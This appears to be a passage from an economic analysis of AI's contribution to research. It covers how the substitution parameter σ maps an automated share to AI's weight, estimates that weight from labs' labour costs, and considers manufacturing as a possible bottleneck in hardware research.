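Anthropic's 26 percent is closer to an automated share, but the weight it implies for AI depends on σ. If σ is 1, the weight would be 0.26. If σ is 0.5, it would be 0.11 with equal amounts of AI and human labour, and 0.01 with ten times as much AI labour as human labour.

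AI's share of the research labour bill would avoid this problem, because that share equals AI's weight for any value of σ if the laboratory minimises its costs. For example, if each researcher cost $4,000 per working day and used $1,000 of AI, AI's weight would be 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.2. Laboratories don't publish the figures needed for a real estimate.

#### Hardware research

Figures like these are much harder to find for hardware research. The benchmark scores and speed-ups reported for chip design don't measure AI's share of the cost of hardware research, and they don't cover research on manufacturing.

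That gap matters because manufacturing research could be the bottleneck. Suppose chip design and manufacturing research are equally important, σ is 0.5, and AI makes design infinitely productive while people still do all the manufacturing research. Hardware research effort would then double, and could quadruple if every chip designer retrained to work on manufacturing. With returns of 5, a lasting doubling of effort would eventually make chips 32 times better than they would otherwise have been, but hardware progress would not keep accelerating.
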